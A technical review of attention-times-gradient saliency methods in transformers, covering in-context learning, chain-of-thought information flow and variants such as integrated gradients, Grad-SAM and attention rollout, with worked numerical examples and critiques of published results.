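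If Yang and colleagues are right, a bright connection from "Positive" to the final token may mostly reflect the model's recognition of the possible labels. That would fit the result for the AGNews article, where isolating the label words made a line break and "The" more probable than any label but didn't change which label ranked highest among the labels. It fits less well with the "foo" and "bar" heads, which read label words and had a decisive effect on the choice between them. The difference may arise because "foo" and "bar" are meaningless labels, so the model has to use the prompt to match them to inputs.

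Computing the map from a different scalar could help settle this. The usual S_pq combines both kinds of help because either can lower a loss over the whole vocabulary. The difference between the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" measures only the model's preference between the two labels. If S_pq stayed high with this scalar, the label words would be helping the model choose.

The same ambiguity affects claims about induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task. They tested twelve models, including GPT2-XL, on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads. Because the two groups have related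 behavior, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt's results make it doubtful that induction heads are responsible for a strong S_pq in large models, even though these heads attend to exactly these label words. Label words could still matter, because the induction score is measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head that matches two reviews by meaning, rather than by identical tokens, could score low on that test and still attend to the labels.

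Labels with several tokens cause a smaller problem. Wang and colleagues tracked only the first token of "Abbreviation", a TREC label. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that some heads copy whole words and attend to the last token of a word instead. A map that tracks only the first token would miss these connections.

### The most detailed retest

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested the whole route with interventions in three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). The models sorted sentences into two classes, mostly with invented labels. Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one place and patched internal states from one prompt into the other. They measured the margin, the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of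 2 means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

Their results broadly support both of Wang and colleagues' hypotheses. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label word. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend from the final token to the label words, and more strongly to those whose class matches the test input.

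To test the writing step, Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one of the opposite class, so that "foo" followed a complaint instead of a compliment. This lowered the margin by 2.87. Patching only the label words' key vectors in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08. The label word may store other details of its sentence, but only the class affected the answer much.

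When they exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt, patching the keys and values at the label words in every layer reproduced the change in margin exactly. They point out that this must happen in any transformer, since the two prompts differ only at those words, so they draw no conclusion from it. They also patched only the values in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen, which is informative because the architecture doesn't guarantee the result, and this reproduced 86% of the effect.

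Patching a limited range of layers also avoids the structural problem of S_pq and S_wp. The final token can read a patched key or value even in the last layer, so a small effect there is a real finding. In Llama, patching the label words after a change of sentence had the largest effects in layers 7 to 20 of 28 and very little effect in the last seven. This agrees with the cuts in Llama 3 8B, where the first half of the layers mattered most. In Qwen, the final token reads the label words later, mainly from layer 21 of 36.

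The class of the test input reaches the final token by a more concentrated route. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 carried 40% of the effect of changing the test input's class, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carried less than 4%. The two heads write in a direction almost unrelated to the one that stores the class at the label words. That direction is adapted to the heads that read it, so the final token doesn't simply hold a copy of what the label words hold.

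No single writing head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads. Removing twenty reading heads lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads left it nearly unchanged. A map of one head would therefore show only a small part of the process, so the sum over a layer is more useful here.

Summing scores across heads can also mislead, because 24 heads in overlapping layers work against whichever label came last. They correct for the reading heads' tendency to favor recent examples, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it. If one of these 24 heads reads the last label directly, its score and a reading head's score for the same connection can have opposite signs. A signed sum would then partly cancel the two, and a sum of absolute values would look like strong support for the label.

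Accuracy also depended on the number of examples. The model retrieved the correct invented label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and their signal makes the reading heads shift attention from the first token, an attention sink, to the label words. When every label is different, most reading heads keep attending to the first token. The effect is strong in Qwen and weaker in Llama.

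Wang and colleagues' main experiments used one example per class, so no label repeated. The labels were ordinary words like "Positive", and GPT2-XL could often answer from the words' meaning without retrieving anything from the examples. Their runs with two examples per class are better evidence that models look up answers at the label words. The strongest of this evidence is the run on LLaMA-33B, which used eight examples per class and the labels "A" and "B".

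## What do the maps show about how a question reaches the answer in longer reasoning?

In the film prompt, 17 tokens separate the first label word from the final token. A model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, may put thousands of tokens between the question and the answer. The answer can draw on the question directly, on a step that used the question, or on a step that used an earlier step. Studies of these routes mostly compare right answers with wrong ones to see where the reasoning went wrong.

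### The question, the phrase and the rationale

Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question often improves a model's answer, but no phrase works best for every question. Yuan and colleagues show a math problem that a model gets right after "Don't think. Just feel." and wrong after "Let's think step by step." To find out what differs inside the model, they divide the text into the question, the phrase (which they call the prompt) and the rationale (the reasoning the model writes). They compute unsigned scores from the loss at the step where the model states its answer, then average them over three groups of connections: question to phrase, question to rationale, and phrase to rationale.

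Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen-14B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. Average scores were higher for the correct answers in all three groups. For the correct answers, the question-to-phrase scores also had a marked peak in the early layers, and the phrase-to-rationale scores rose slightly with depth. The question-to-rationale scores stayed low through most layers for both correct and incorrect answers. They conclude that in good reasoning, information moves first from the question to the phrase, and then from both to the rationale.

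The early peak is partly built into the measure, for the same reason that scores into label words fall with depth. The gap between correct and incorrect answers is more informative because both are measured at the same layers. The head analysis adds little because it describes the strongest heads partly by their position within a layer, and that order is arbitrary.

These are raw scores, so they also depend on the model's confidence through the factor 1 − p. If the model is more confident when it is right, this factor should lower the scores of correct answers, whether the loss is for the model's own answer or for the true one. Correct answers scored higher instead, which counts in favor of the finding. But a model that has just written "so 18 eggs are left" will probably give 18 as its answer with near certainty, right or wrong. The factor is then tiny but still differs tenfold between probabilities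 of 0.99 and 0.999, so a few low-confidence answers could dominate an average over 50 cases. Yuan and colleagues did not test for this or convert the scores to shares.

The length of the rationale also affects the averages in two of the three groups. A question of 60 tokens and a rationale of 100 have 6,000 connections between them, and doubling the rationale doubles that number. If the same few connections account for all the saliency in both cases, the longer rationale gets half the average. Wrong answers that follow long, wandering rationales would therefore score lower in those two groups. The question-to-phrase average doesn't have this flaw, so it is the best evidence of the three.

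### Choosing a phrase by its scores

Yuan and colleagues used the scores to choose among nine phrases, ranging from "Let's think step by step." to "By the fact that the earth is round,". For each phrase, the model writes a rationale and an answer, and the method computes a weighted sum of the three averages over selected layers and heads. The more accurate version keeps the three answers with the highest sums and returns the most common one.

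On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B from 64.52% with the best single phrase to 66.34%, and that of Qwen-14B from 60.50% to 62.81%. The gain for LLaMA-3-8B is 24 questions out of 1,319. The comparison is demanding because finding the best phrase requires trying all nine on the test questions. A plain majority vote over the nine phrases did much worse, at 52.54% and 28.22%. However, LLaMA-2-13B got 32.78%, slightly below its best single phrase.

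How much of the gain comes from the scores, and how much from voting? Results for LLaMA-3-8B on three other tasks give some idea:

| Task | Average of the nine phrases | Best single phrase | Answer with the highest score | Majority of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.4 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 59.7 |
| Causal Judgement | 8.4 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 22.8 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 42.4 |

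(Accuracy in percent. The averages follow from the results that Yuan and colleagues give for each phrase.)

Taking the answer with the highest score is much better than picking a phrase at random, so the scores carry information about which answers are right. But it is worse than using the best phrase throughout, and the method beats that only with the vote. Using three answers was also the best of the settings tried. The version that uses less compute, which stops at the first phrase above a threshold, is sensitive to tuning as well. On GSM8K it got 65.36% with a threshold of 0.0000055, but 62.77% with 0.000006.

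Part of the information may be about format. Causal Judgement has yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give about 50%, yet no phrase got LLaMA-3-8B above 16%. Many of its outputs probably contained no answer that the text patterns could recognize. A score that favors outputs with a clearly stated answer would help on such a task even if it did not measure the quality of the reasoning.

The method selects among finished answers without changing the model's attention, so it tests whether the scores predict correct answers, but not whether a weak link between the question and the phrase causes wrong ones.

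### A separate loss for every token

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long thinking segment and then a summary that contains the answer. Xu and colleagues score such texts with a method they call Step-Saliency. Instead of one loss for the answer, it uses a separate loss L_t for each token t that the model generates:

I_t←k = (1/H) Σ_h | A_tk · ∂L_t/∂A_tk |

Here H is the number of heads, and k is an earlier position. For each loss, they keep only the attention row of the position that makes the prediction, and they divide that row by its total. This requires a backward pass for every token. A single pass on the combined loss would mix a row's effect on its own prediction with its effect on later ones. (The formula gives the row the same index as the token, but a token's own row can only affect the tokens after it. An implementation needs the row of token t − 1.)

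The next step is to pool the scores. A simple program splits the thinking segment into steps at punctuation and line breaks, and a manual check of 100 texts found that it placed 99% of the boundaries correctly. The link from step i to step j is the average of the normalized scores over all pairs of tokens in the two steps:

M_j←i = (1 / (n_j n_i)) Σ_t Σ_k s_t←k

where s is the normalized score, n_i and n_j are the numbers of tokens in the two steps, t runs over step j and k over step i. A text with 40 steps thus becomes a grid small enough to read.

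This design avoids two problems of the earlier maps. Dividing each row by its total removes the effect of confidence. Because every row has its own loss, all rows can have nonzero scores even in the last layer, so the scores don't have to shift towards the final token in later layers.

The map records only direct reading. Suppose step 2 works out that a train takes three hours, step 9 repeats this, and the summary takes the number from step 9. The map then shows a link from step 9 to the summary but none from step 2, even though the number was worked out there. Most of the token losses are also for ordinary words, so a map of the thinking segment largely shows what the model used to write its sentences, whether or not those sentences mattered for the answer.

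Block averages depend on length here as well. If half of each token's score falls on tokens in its own step, the block average is 0.05 for a 10-token step and 0.005 for a 100-token step, so the steps in a text with shorter steps will appear more focused on themselves.

### Two patterns in wrong answers

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. In the model's early layers, each step of a correct answer was visibly linked to the question and to several earlier steps. In incorrect answers, most of the score was on the current step and its immediate neighbors, a pattern the researchers call Shallow Lock-in.

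In the late layers, links to the thinking segment weakened for both right and wrong answers, but faster for wrong ones. The summary of a wrong answer drew mainly on itself and the last few steps, while the summary of a right answer still drew on several earlier steps. The paper calls this Deep Decay. Both patterns appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, a Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

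Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation. A model that has already gone wrong may repeat itself, recheck its last result or break off early, and any of these could produce a map with strong links to nearby text. Testing whether the flow of information shown in the map leads to the errors or results from them requires changing that flow and seeing how the answers change.

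### Changing the flow while the model writes

The intervention that Xu and colleagues designed, StepFlow, has two parts. The part called Odds-Equal Bridge works in the first quarter of the layers and sets a minimum for the attention a head gives to a "bridge" of earlier text. While the model is thinking, the bridge is the question. While it writes the summary, the bridge is the thinking segment. The minimum is

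min( √(n_B / (n_B + n_S)), 0.15 )

where n_B is the number of tokens in the bridge and n_S the number in the current segment. With a question of 100 tokens and 1,000 tokens of thinking, the minimum is 0.15. After 10,000 tokens of thinking, it is about 0.10. If a head gives 0.05 of its attention to the question, 0.75 to the thinking so far and 0.20 to other text, StepFlow changes the shares to 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. It does so by adding a constant to the scores of each group before the softmax, so the proportions within a group stay the same.

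The part called Step Momentum Injection works in the last quarter of the layers. At the start of each new step, it averages the value vectors of the previous step, multiplies the average by 0.06 and adds the result to the residual stream.

StepFlow adjusts raw attention weights and value vectors without computing an attention-times-gradient score while the model runs. Its interventions match the two patterns only loosely. Shallow Lock-in is a concentration on the current step at the expense of the question and earlier steps, but the bridge treats all thinking as one group, so it increases attention to the question without moving any from the current step to earlier ones. Deep Decay is a loss of early steps, but the injection carries only the previous step forward. As the paper describes it, the injected vector also skips the head's output matrix, so it isn't obvious that later layers can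 use it as the content of that step.

The method nonetheless raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-32B from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The best rival method, prompting the model to plan first, reached 59.5%. The gain on AIME24, the previous year's problems, was only 1.9 points. Each accuracy is an average over 16 attempts per problem. For the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B on AIME25, the reported 95% interval is 58% to 66%, about what 480 independent attempts would give. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

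Removing one part at a time showed that both contribute in GPT-OSS-20B:

| Version | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Odds-Equal Bridge only | 64.5 | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| Step Momentum Injection only | 64.0 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| Both | 69.2 | 70.3 | 79.5 |

(Accuracy in percent, from Xu and colleagues.)

StepFlow makes generation about a third slower, so they also compared it with other ways to spend the extra computation. The figures are for R1-Distill-32B on AIME24 and AIME25 together:

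| Method | Computation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.0× | 63.8 |
| Longer reasoning | 1.35× | 65.0 |
| StepFlow | 1.35× | 70.6 |
| Majority of 2 answers | 2.0× | 66.5 |
| StepFlow, majority of 2 answers | 2.7× | 73.5 |
| Majority of 4 answers | 4.0× | 68.5 |
| Majority of 8 answers | 8.0× | 70.2 |

StepFlow alone did slightly better than a vote over eight answers, with about a sixth of the computation. Extra computation therefore doesn't explain why it improves the models.

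It is unclear whether StepFlow works by repairing the patterns in the maps. After it was applied, the early layers showed stronger links from the question to the thinking and weaker links within steps. Some of this change is automatic, because StepFlow directly raises the attention weights on the question, and the attention weight is a factor in the score.

Xu and colleagues offer the choice of layers as more specific evidence that early and late layers fail in different ways. The gains were largest with a quarter of the layers at each end and shrank when they widened both ranges to a third or a half. But every version they compared included the outermost layers. They didn't try applying the two parts only to the middle layers or swapping them, which would have tested the claim better.

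A check on the step boundaries is more convincing. GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.8% on GPQA-Diamond with boundaries at random positions, compared with 70.3% with the real ones and 65.2% without StepFlow. The 66.8% is almost exactly what Odds-Equal Bridge achieved alone, as expected if the injection needs real steps and the bridge doesn't. On this evidence, the injection's benefit doesn't come only from disturbing the model at random.

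In one AIME24 problem, the unmodified model derived the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ, but left out the second when adding them up and answered 593. With StepFlow, it kept both and reached the correct answer, 540. Errors of this kind and forgotten premises made up 72% of the errors that StepFlow corrected, while conceptual errors made up 10% to 14%.

The number of corrections behind these percentages is unclear. The paper refers to 60 problems that the baseline got wrong and StepFlow got right, but AIME24 and AIME25 contain only 60 problems between them, and the unmodified R1-Distill-32B solves well over half of those. The 60 may include every problem examined, or it may count single attempts. Xu and colleagues also write that StepFlow corrects propagation errors at five to seven times the rate of conceptual ones, but the percentages are shares of the corrections and aren't compared with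 how common each kind of error was among all the mistakes. If conceptual errors made up only 12% of all the mistakes, StepFlow would be correcting both kinds at the same rate. They call the causal link between the patterns and the improvement "suggestive rather than formally proved", which seems right.

### Relevant and irrelevant text

A model can also fail by using the wrong part of what it has read. Three studies labeled the relevant part of a text in advance and checked whether the scores identified it.

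Tang and colleagues built puzzles for Llama-3.1-8B in which a few sentences ("Mary got the apple", "Mary journeyed to the bathroom") determine where an object was. They scattered these supporting sentences among unrelated documents, decoys (similar sentences about other objects), and stray emojis. They measured attention by counting how often tokens of each kind were among those with the largest attention weights. Unrelated documents accounted for about 70% of these tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong. The attention-times-gradient scores were far higher for the supporting sentences and the decoys than for unrelated text.

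This favors the scores over raw attention, but the comparison is uneven. The attention measure counts tokens regardless of the size of their weights, while the other measure takes size into account. The gradient also comes from the loss for the correct answer, so it contains information that attention doesn't have. The scores were high for relevant text whether the answer was right or wrong, so they showed which sentences mattered but not whether the model had used them properly.

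Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied logic problems in which a model has to chain several premises together. They gave Llama-2-13B the premises in the order of the proof, in a shuffled order, or in the right order with irrelevant premises added. They measured what share of the saliency score into the first reasoning step came from the premise where the proof starts. In the first five layers, this share averaged 0.34 for ordered premises, 0.20 for shuffled ones and 0.08 with irrelevant ones added. That premise had the highest score in 65%, 18% and 16% of the problems, respectively.

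The drop with irrelevant premises is hard to interpret because the scores are shares of a total. An even split gives each premise 0.20 when there are 5 premises and 0.05 when there are 20, even if the model is no more distracted than before. Shuffling doesn't change the number of premises, so the fall from 0.34 to 0.20 is better evidence. But the starting premise also comes first in the ordered version, so a model that favored whichever premise came first would produce the same result.

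The effect of order was also much weaker in arithmetic. On word problems with shuffled sentences, the share in the first five layers of Llama-2-13B was 0.165, compared with 0.169 in the original order, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's late layers did show a difference (0.160 compared with 0.197). Qwen-14B showed no difference in early or late layers.

A strong focus on recent text is normal in the logic problems. The two preceding steps supplied 72% of the early-layer score into each new step when the premises were in order and 73% when they were shuffled. In Qwen-14B, the share was somewhat higher than average when the model invented a premise (66% instead of 60% with ordered premises), which fits the idea behind Shallow Lock-in that too much of this focus goes with errors.

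*METER* asks three kinds of questions about a short passage: what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if the past had been different. Qwen3-4B answered 87%, 53% and 43% of them correctly, choosing from five options. For 500 passages, people marked the sentences that contained the evidence. The study then compared the average scores from the evidence, and from the rest of the passage, to the option that the model chose:

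| Question about | Answer | Evidence to option | Other text to option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | Right | 0.169 | 0.095 | 1.8 |
| A cause | Wrong | 0.125 | 0.126 | 1.0 |
| A new action | Right | 0.114 | 0.086 | 1.3 |
| A new action | Wrong | 0.094 | 0.086 | 1.1 |
| A different past | Right | 0.110 | 0.081 | 1.4 |
| A different past | Wrong | 0.099 | 0.088 | 1.1 |

(Shares averaged over layers, from *METER*. The ratios follow from them.)

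Because the values are shares, the larger share from the chosen option to the final token in wrong answers would by itself reduce the evidence's share. This does not affect the ratio, which was lower for wrong answers to all three kinds of questions. In the two harder kinds, the evidence still had about two thirds of the share it had in questions about causes, so *METER* goes too far in describing the use of context there as negligible.

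The options themselves explain some of the difference, because a wrong answer is a different piece of text from the right one. In questions about causes, 55% of Qwen3-4B's wrong choices were true but irrelevant facts from the passage. Such an option repeats words from the irrelevant sentences, so we would expect it to have a stronger link to those sentences whatever the reason the model chose it.

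### Interventions on the evidence and the text

Of these three studies, only *METER* changed the connections it had scored. It deleted the connections from the evidence to the answer options by setting their attention weights to zero, which the paper calls masking. Deletion in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy on questions about causes from 82.7% to 57.9%, but hardly changed accuracy on the other two kinds of questions. Deletion from layer 25 onwards had no effect.

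The large drop confirms that these connections matter for questions about causes, as the map suggested, though the experiment had no control that deleted the same number of other connections. The conclusion that the model answers the harder questions from its own knowledge is less secure, because the deletion left two routes from the evidence to the answer. The question comes after the passage, so its tokens can attend to the evidence and pass information on to the options, and the final token can attend to the evidence directly. Removing the evidence from the passage would show whether the model needs it.

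In a further experiment, *METER* repeated the evidence as a separate part of the prompt. This slightly raised the evidence's share of the score, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points across three models. However, the models also confused cause and effect more often. For Qwen3-4B, these errors rose from 22 to 35 on questions about new actions.

Liu and colleagues also changed the text, by prompting a model to link related premises, discard those unrelated to the question and put the rest in order before reasoning. On the hardest logic problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 53.5% with an ordinary chain of thought to 88.7%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 44.3% to 77.7%. These large gains can be explained without the maps, because earlier work had already shown that irrelevant and disordered premises cause models to make mistakes, and tidying the premises helps whatever the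 internal reason.

Tang and colleagues intervene during training, using their easier-to-compute substitute for the scores, the gradient at each token's input vector. They treat tokens with a below-average gradient as noise, subtract a small multiple of the gradient from those tokens' input vectors, and then train the model on the altered input. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6 to 50.9 points on LongBench-E, a collection of tasks with long inputs, while ordinary training on the same source data gave 48.7. Almost three quarters of the gain came from the programming tasks.

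The change they describe as removing noise subtracts the gradient of the loss from the input vectors of the tokens that seemed to matter least. Subtracting this gradient is a way to lower the loss, so it moves the vectors in a direction that makes the correct answer more probable. The training may well be useful, but its success doesn't show that the scores had identified what was distracting the model.

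## What do the main variants change?

The plain product leaves out the curvature of the loss and scores one connection at a time, although information often travels through several. In a sum of scores, many weak ones can cancel a few strong ones. The score also compares the model with one in which the connection carries nothing, and researchers sometimes want a different comparison. They have changed the formula to address each of these problems, but the changes usually have drawbacks.

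### Averaging the slope

Hao and colleagues deal with curvature. Their method, self-attention attribution, sets all the attention weights in one layer to zero, raises them together to their actual values, and averages the gradient along the way:

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

F is the model's output, A_h is the attention matrix of head h, A stands for the matrices of all heads in the layer, and α is the fraction of the actual weights. A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

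Attr_h(A) ≈ (A_h / m) ⊙ Σ_k ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h, for k = 1 to m

They use 20 steps. With a single step, the formula is the plain product.

In the three-token example, with the loss as F, the label word's gradient is −1.5 when all the weights are zero, because both answers are then equally likely. It is −1.133 at the actual weights, and it averages −1.314 between the two. Multiplying this average by the label word's weight of 0.20 gives a score of −0.263. The text word's average gradient is 0.438, so its score is +0.044.

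| Connection | Plain score | Averaged score | Loss with it minus loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label word | −0.227 | −0.263 | −0.270 |
| Text word | +0.038 | +0.044 | +0.037 |
| Both together | −0.189 | −0.219 | −0.219 |

The averaged scores add up exactly to the loss with attention minus the loss without it (0.474 − 0.693 = −0.219). This property is called completeness, and the plain scores lack it. Approximating the average with twenty steps gives a total of −0.218.

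Completeness guarantees only the total of the scores. Averaging brings the label word's score closer to the effect of deleting that connection alone, but moves the text word's score further from the effect of deleting its own connection. This happens because every weight in the layer shrinks along the path, so the method divides up the effect of removing them all. The averaged score is therefore not guaranteed to estimate the effect of a single deletion better than the unaveraged score does.

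Hao and colleagues use the model's output for the correct class instead of the loss, so a positive score means that the attention supports the correct answer. They tested BERT on four classification tasks. In one example, where BERT had to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, the separator token had large attention weights but small scores. The highest scores were between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. Each layer needs 20 backward passes, or 240 for BERT's 12 layers, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens.

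### Attribution trees

A map for every layer is a lot to read, so Hao and colleagues condense the maps into a tree:

1. Add up the scores of all heads in each layer.
2. In each layer below the last, keep the connections that score more than 40% of that layer's maximum.
3. Start the tree with the token that has the highest total score as a destination, over all layers.
4. Go down from the second-highest layer to the lowest. Whenever a kept connection leads from a new token to one already in the tree, add the new token.
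5. Connect the tokens in the tree to the classification token, where BERT produces its answer.

This is a shortcut for the harder problem of finding the tree with the highest total score after a penalty for each connection. In the tree for a positive film review, one half of the sentence led to "has" and the other half to "spirit", and both words led to the verb "matched".

The trees are easy to read but leave out a lot. Each token can join only once, so if two other words both attend to "loved", the tree shows only one of these links. The 40% threshold is also relative to each layer's maximum, so a layer that hardly affects the answer can add as many branches as one that determines it.

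Hao and colleagues also used the scores to attack the model. They took the words at the ends of the highest-scoring connections and inserted them into other texts at the same relative positions. On pairs where the first sentence implies the second, adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8%. This shows that the scores can find patterns the model relies on too heavily. Part of the drop may come from inserting odd words of any kind, because the comparison is with unaltered texts.

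### Is zero attention neutral?

Completeness is useful only if the starting point is meaningful. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, object that zero attention is not a neutral state in an ordinary transformer. Other heads remain active, and the residual stream carries each token's vector past the attention layer, so the model may already favor an answer when all the weights in the path are zero.

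They say Hao and colleagues scale one head while the others stay unchanged. The published formula scales all the heads in a layer together, so this part of the objection is too strong. But the attention in every other layer and the residual stream do stay active.

The three-token model has no residual stream and only one head, so its zero point is neutral, with a probability of one half for each answer. Suppose again that another component adds a fixed amount to the logit of "Positive", raising its final probability to 0.99. At zero attention, the probability of "Positive" is already 0.98. The averaged scores shrink to −0.0078 for the label word and +0.0013 for the text word. They still add up to the difference in loss, which is now only −0.0065.

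Completeness therefore still holds arithmetically despite the objection, but a score can't be read as the share of the whole prediction that a connection supplied. A score measures what the layer adds to everything the rest of the model does, which is sensible for studying one layer. Comparing layers is riskier because each has its own starting point, and the totals for all layers need not add up to the model's output.

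Ouyang and colleagues fix the problem by changing the model. Their classifier uses eye and head movements recorded by a pair of glasses to detect when the wearer switches tasks. It has a single attention head with no residual connection around it, so zero attention gives the same output for every input. This works for a small network that researchers train themselves. But removing the residual connections from a trained language model would break it, so the fix can't help explain existing language models.

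### Keeping only positive gradients

Many uses of saliency need one score per token, which means adding up scores over connections, heads and layers. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) found that this often fails in BERT. Many attention weights were close to zero but had negative gradients, and the sum of their negative scores could cancel the few large positive ones.

Grad-SAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

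H = A ⊙ ReLU(∂s/∂A)

r_i = (1/LMN) Σ_l Σ_m Σ_j H_ij

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, s is the logit of the correct class, and r_i is the score of token i. L, M and N are the numbers of layers, heads per layer and tokens. Because s is a logit, positive gradients mark connections that support the class. In the three-token example, if s is the difference between the two logits, the label word keeps its score of +0.6 and the text word's score changes from −0.1 to 0.

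Anyone applying the formula should check the direction of the sum. Barkan and colleagues interpret A_ij as the attention that token i receives from token j, but the rows of the matrix their formula produces represent destination tokens, so scoring a token as a source requires summing its column.

To test the rankings, they kept the top 20% of tokens in each news article, or 30% in each IMDb film review, masked the others and measured BERT's F1 score:

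| Ranking | AGNews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Positive gradients only | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| Full text, nothing masked | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Removing the negative gradients makes almost all the difference. Multiplying by the attention weight afterwards adds one point on AGNews and 0.3 on IMDb.

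The plain product did worse than attention alone in this test but better in a second one. When Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20% of tokens instead of keeping them, the plain product caused a larger drop in accuracy than attention weights on all four of their datasets. Grad-SAM did better still, with a drop of 19.5 points on short film reviews, compared with 15.2 for the plain product. On AGNews, however, ranking tokens by the classification token's attention caused a larger drop than Grad-SAM, 17.7 points compared with 14.0.

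After clipping, the total no longer estimates the effect of deleting all of a token's connections. Suppose a token has one connection that scores +0.05 and 40 that score −0.002 each. Their sum is −0.03, so deleting them all should raise the logit by about 0.03, but the clipped total of +0.05 makes the token look helpful. Clipping is reasonable for finding evidence in favor of an answer, but it cannot show evidence against the answer or whether the two balance.

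### Tracing routes through several layers

When content from "loved" reaches the final token through "minute", Grad-SAM credits the last step to "minute" alone. Attention rollout, the method that *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* introduced, follows such routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

R_l = (0.5 A_l + 0.5 I) R_(l−1)

A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I represents the residual stream, through which every position keeps its own content. R starts as I. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route between two positions and adds up the products for all routes.

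In the six-layer model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout agreed much better than raw attention with the effect of replacing each word. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The benefit was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

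The same paper warns that rollout favors early tokens in decoder-only models. Suppose there are three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, rollout gives the first token 32% of the last token's row and the second token 24%. After 12 layers, the first token's share is 94%, because it can attend only to itself and so keeps any share that reaches it.

Rollout also uses only attention weights, so its result is the same whichever answer one wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply gradient-weighted maps instead:

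Ā = the average over heads of (A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

Here y is the output for the class of interest, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. R again starts as the identity matrix, and the second line runs once per layer, from the first layer to the last. At the end, the row of R for the position that produces the answer (row 27 in the film prompt) has one score per input token.

A model small enough to work through by hand shows what this changes. It has two layers with one head each, and four positions: "Review" (a sink), "loved", "minute" and the final colon. Each position holds one number, the evidence for "Positive", which starts at 4 at "loved" and 0 elsewhere. Each head adds an attention-weighted sum of these numbers to the number at its destination position. The number at the colon after layer 2 is the logit difference.

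In layer 1, "minute" gives weights of 0.5 to "Review", 0.4 to "loved" and 0.1 to itself, while the colon gives 0.9 to "Review" and 0.1 to itself. In layer 2, the colon gives 0.6 to "Review", 0.3 to "minute" and 0.1 to itself. So layer 1 moves 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from "loved" to "minute", and layer 2 moves 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 from "minute" to the colon.

Each step of the route has an attention-times-gradient score of 0.48. For the link from "minute" to the colon, this is 0.3 × 1.6. For the link from "loved" to "minute", the gradient is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and 0.4 × 1.2 is also 0.48. That makes sense, since deleting either link would remove all the evidence. The rule of Chefer and colleagues then multiplies the two scores to get 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 for "loved":

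| Source | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues | Drop in logit difference if its starting content is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 0.585 | 0 | 0 |
| "loved" | 0.030 | 0.230 | 0.48 |
| "minute" | 0.083 | 0.480 | 0 |
| The colon | 0.303 | 1 | 0 |

Rollout gives most of its weight to the sink and almost none to the word that matters. The gradient-weighted rule gives the sink nothing and finds "loved", although the colon never reads it directly. (The colon's own score of 1 comes from the identity matrix and has no meaning here.)

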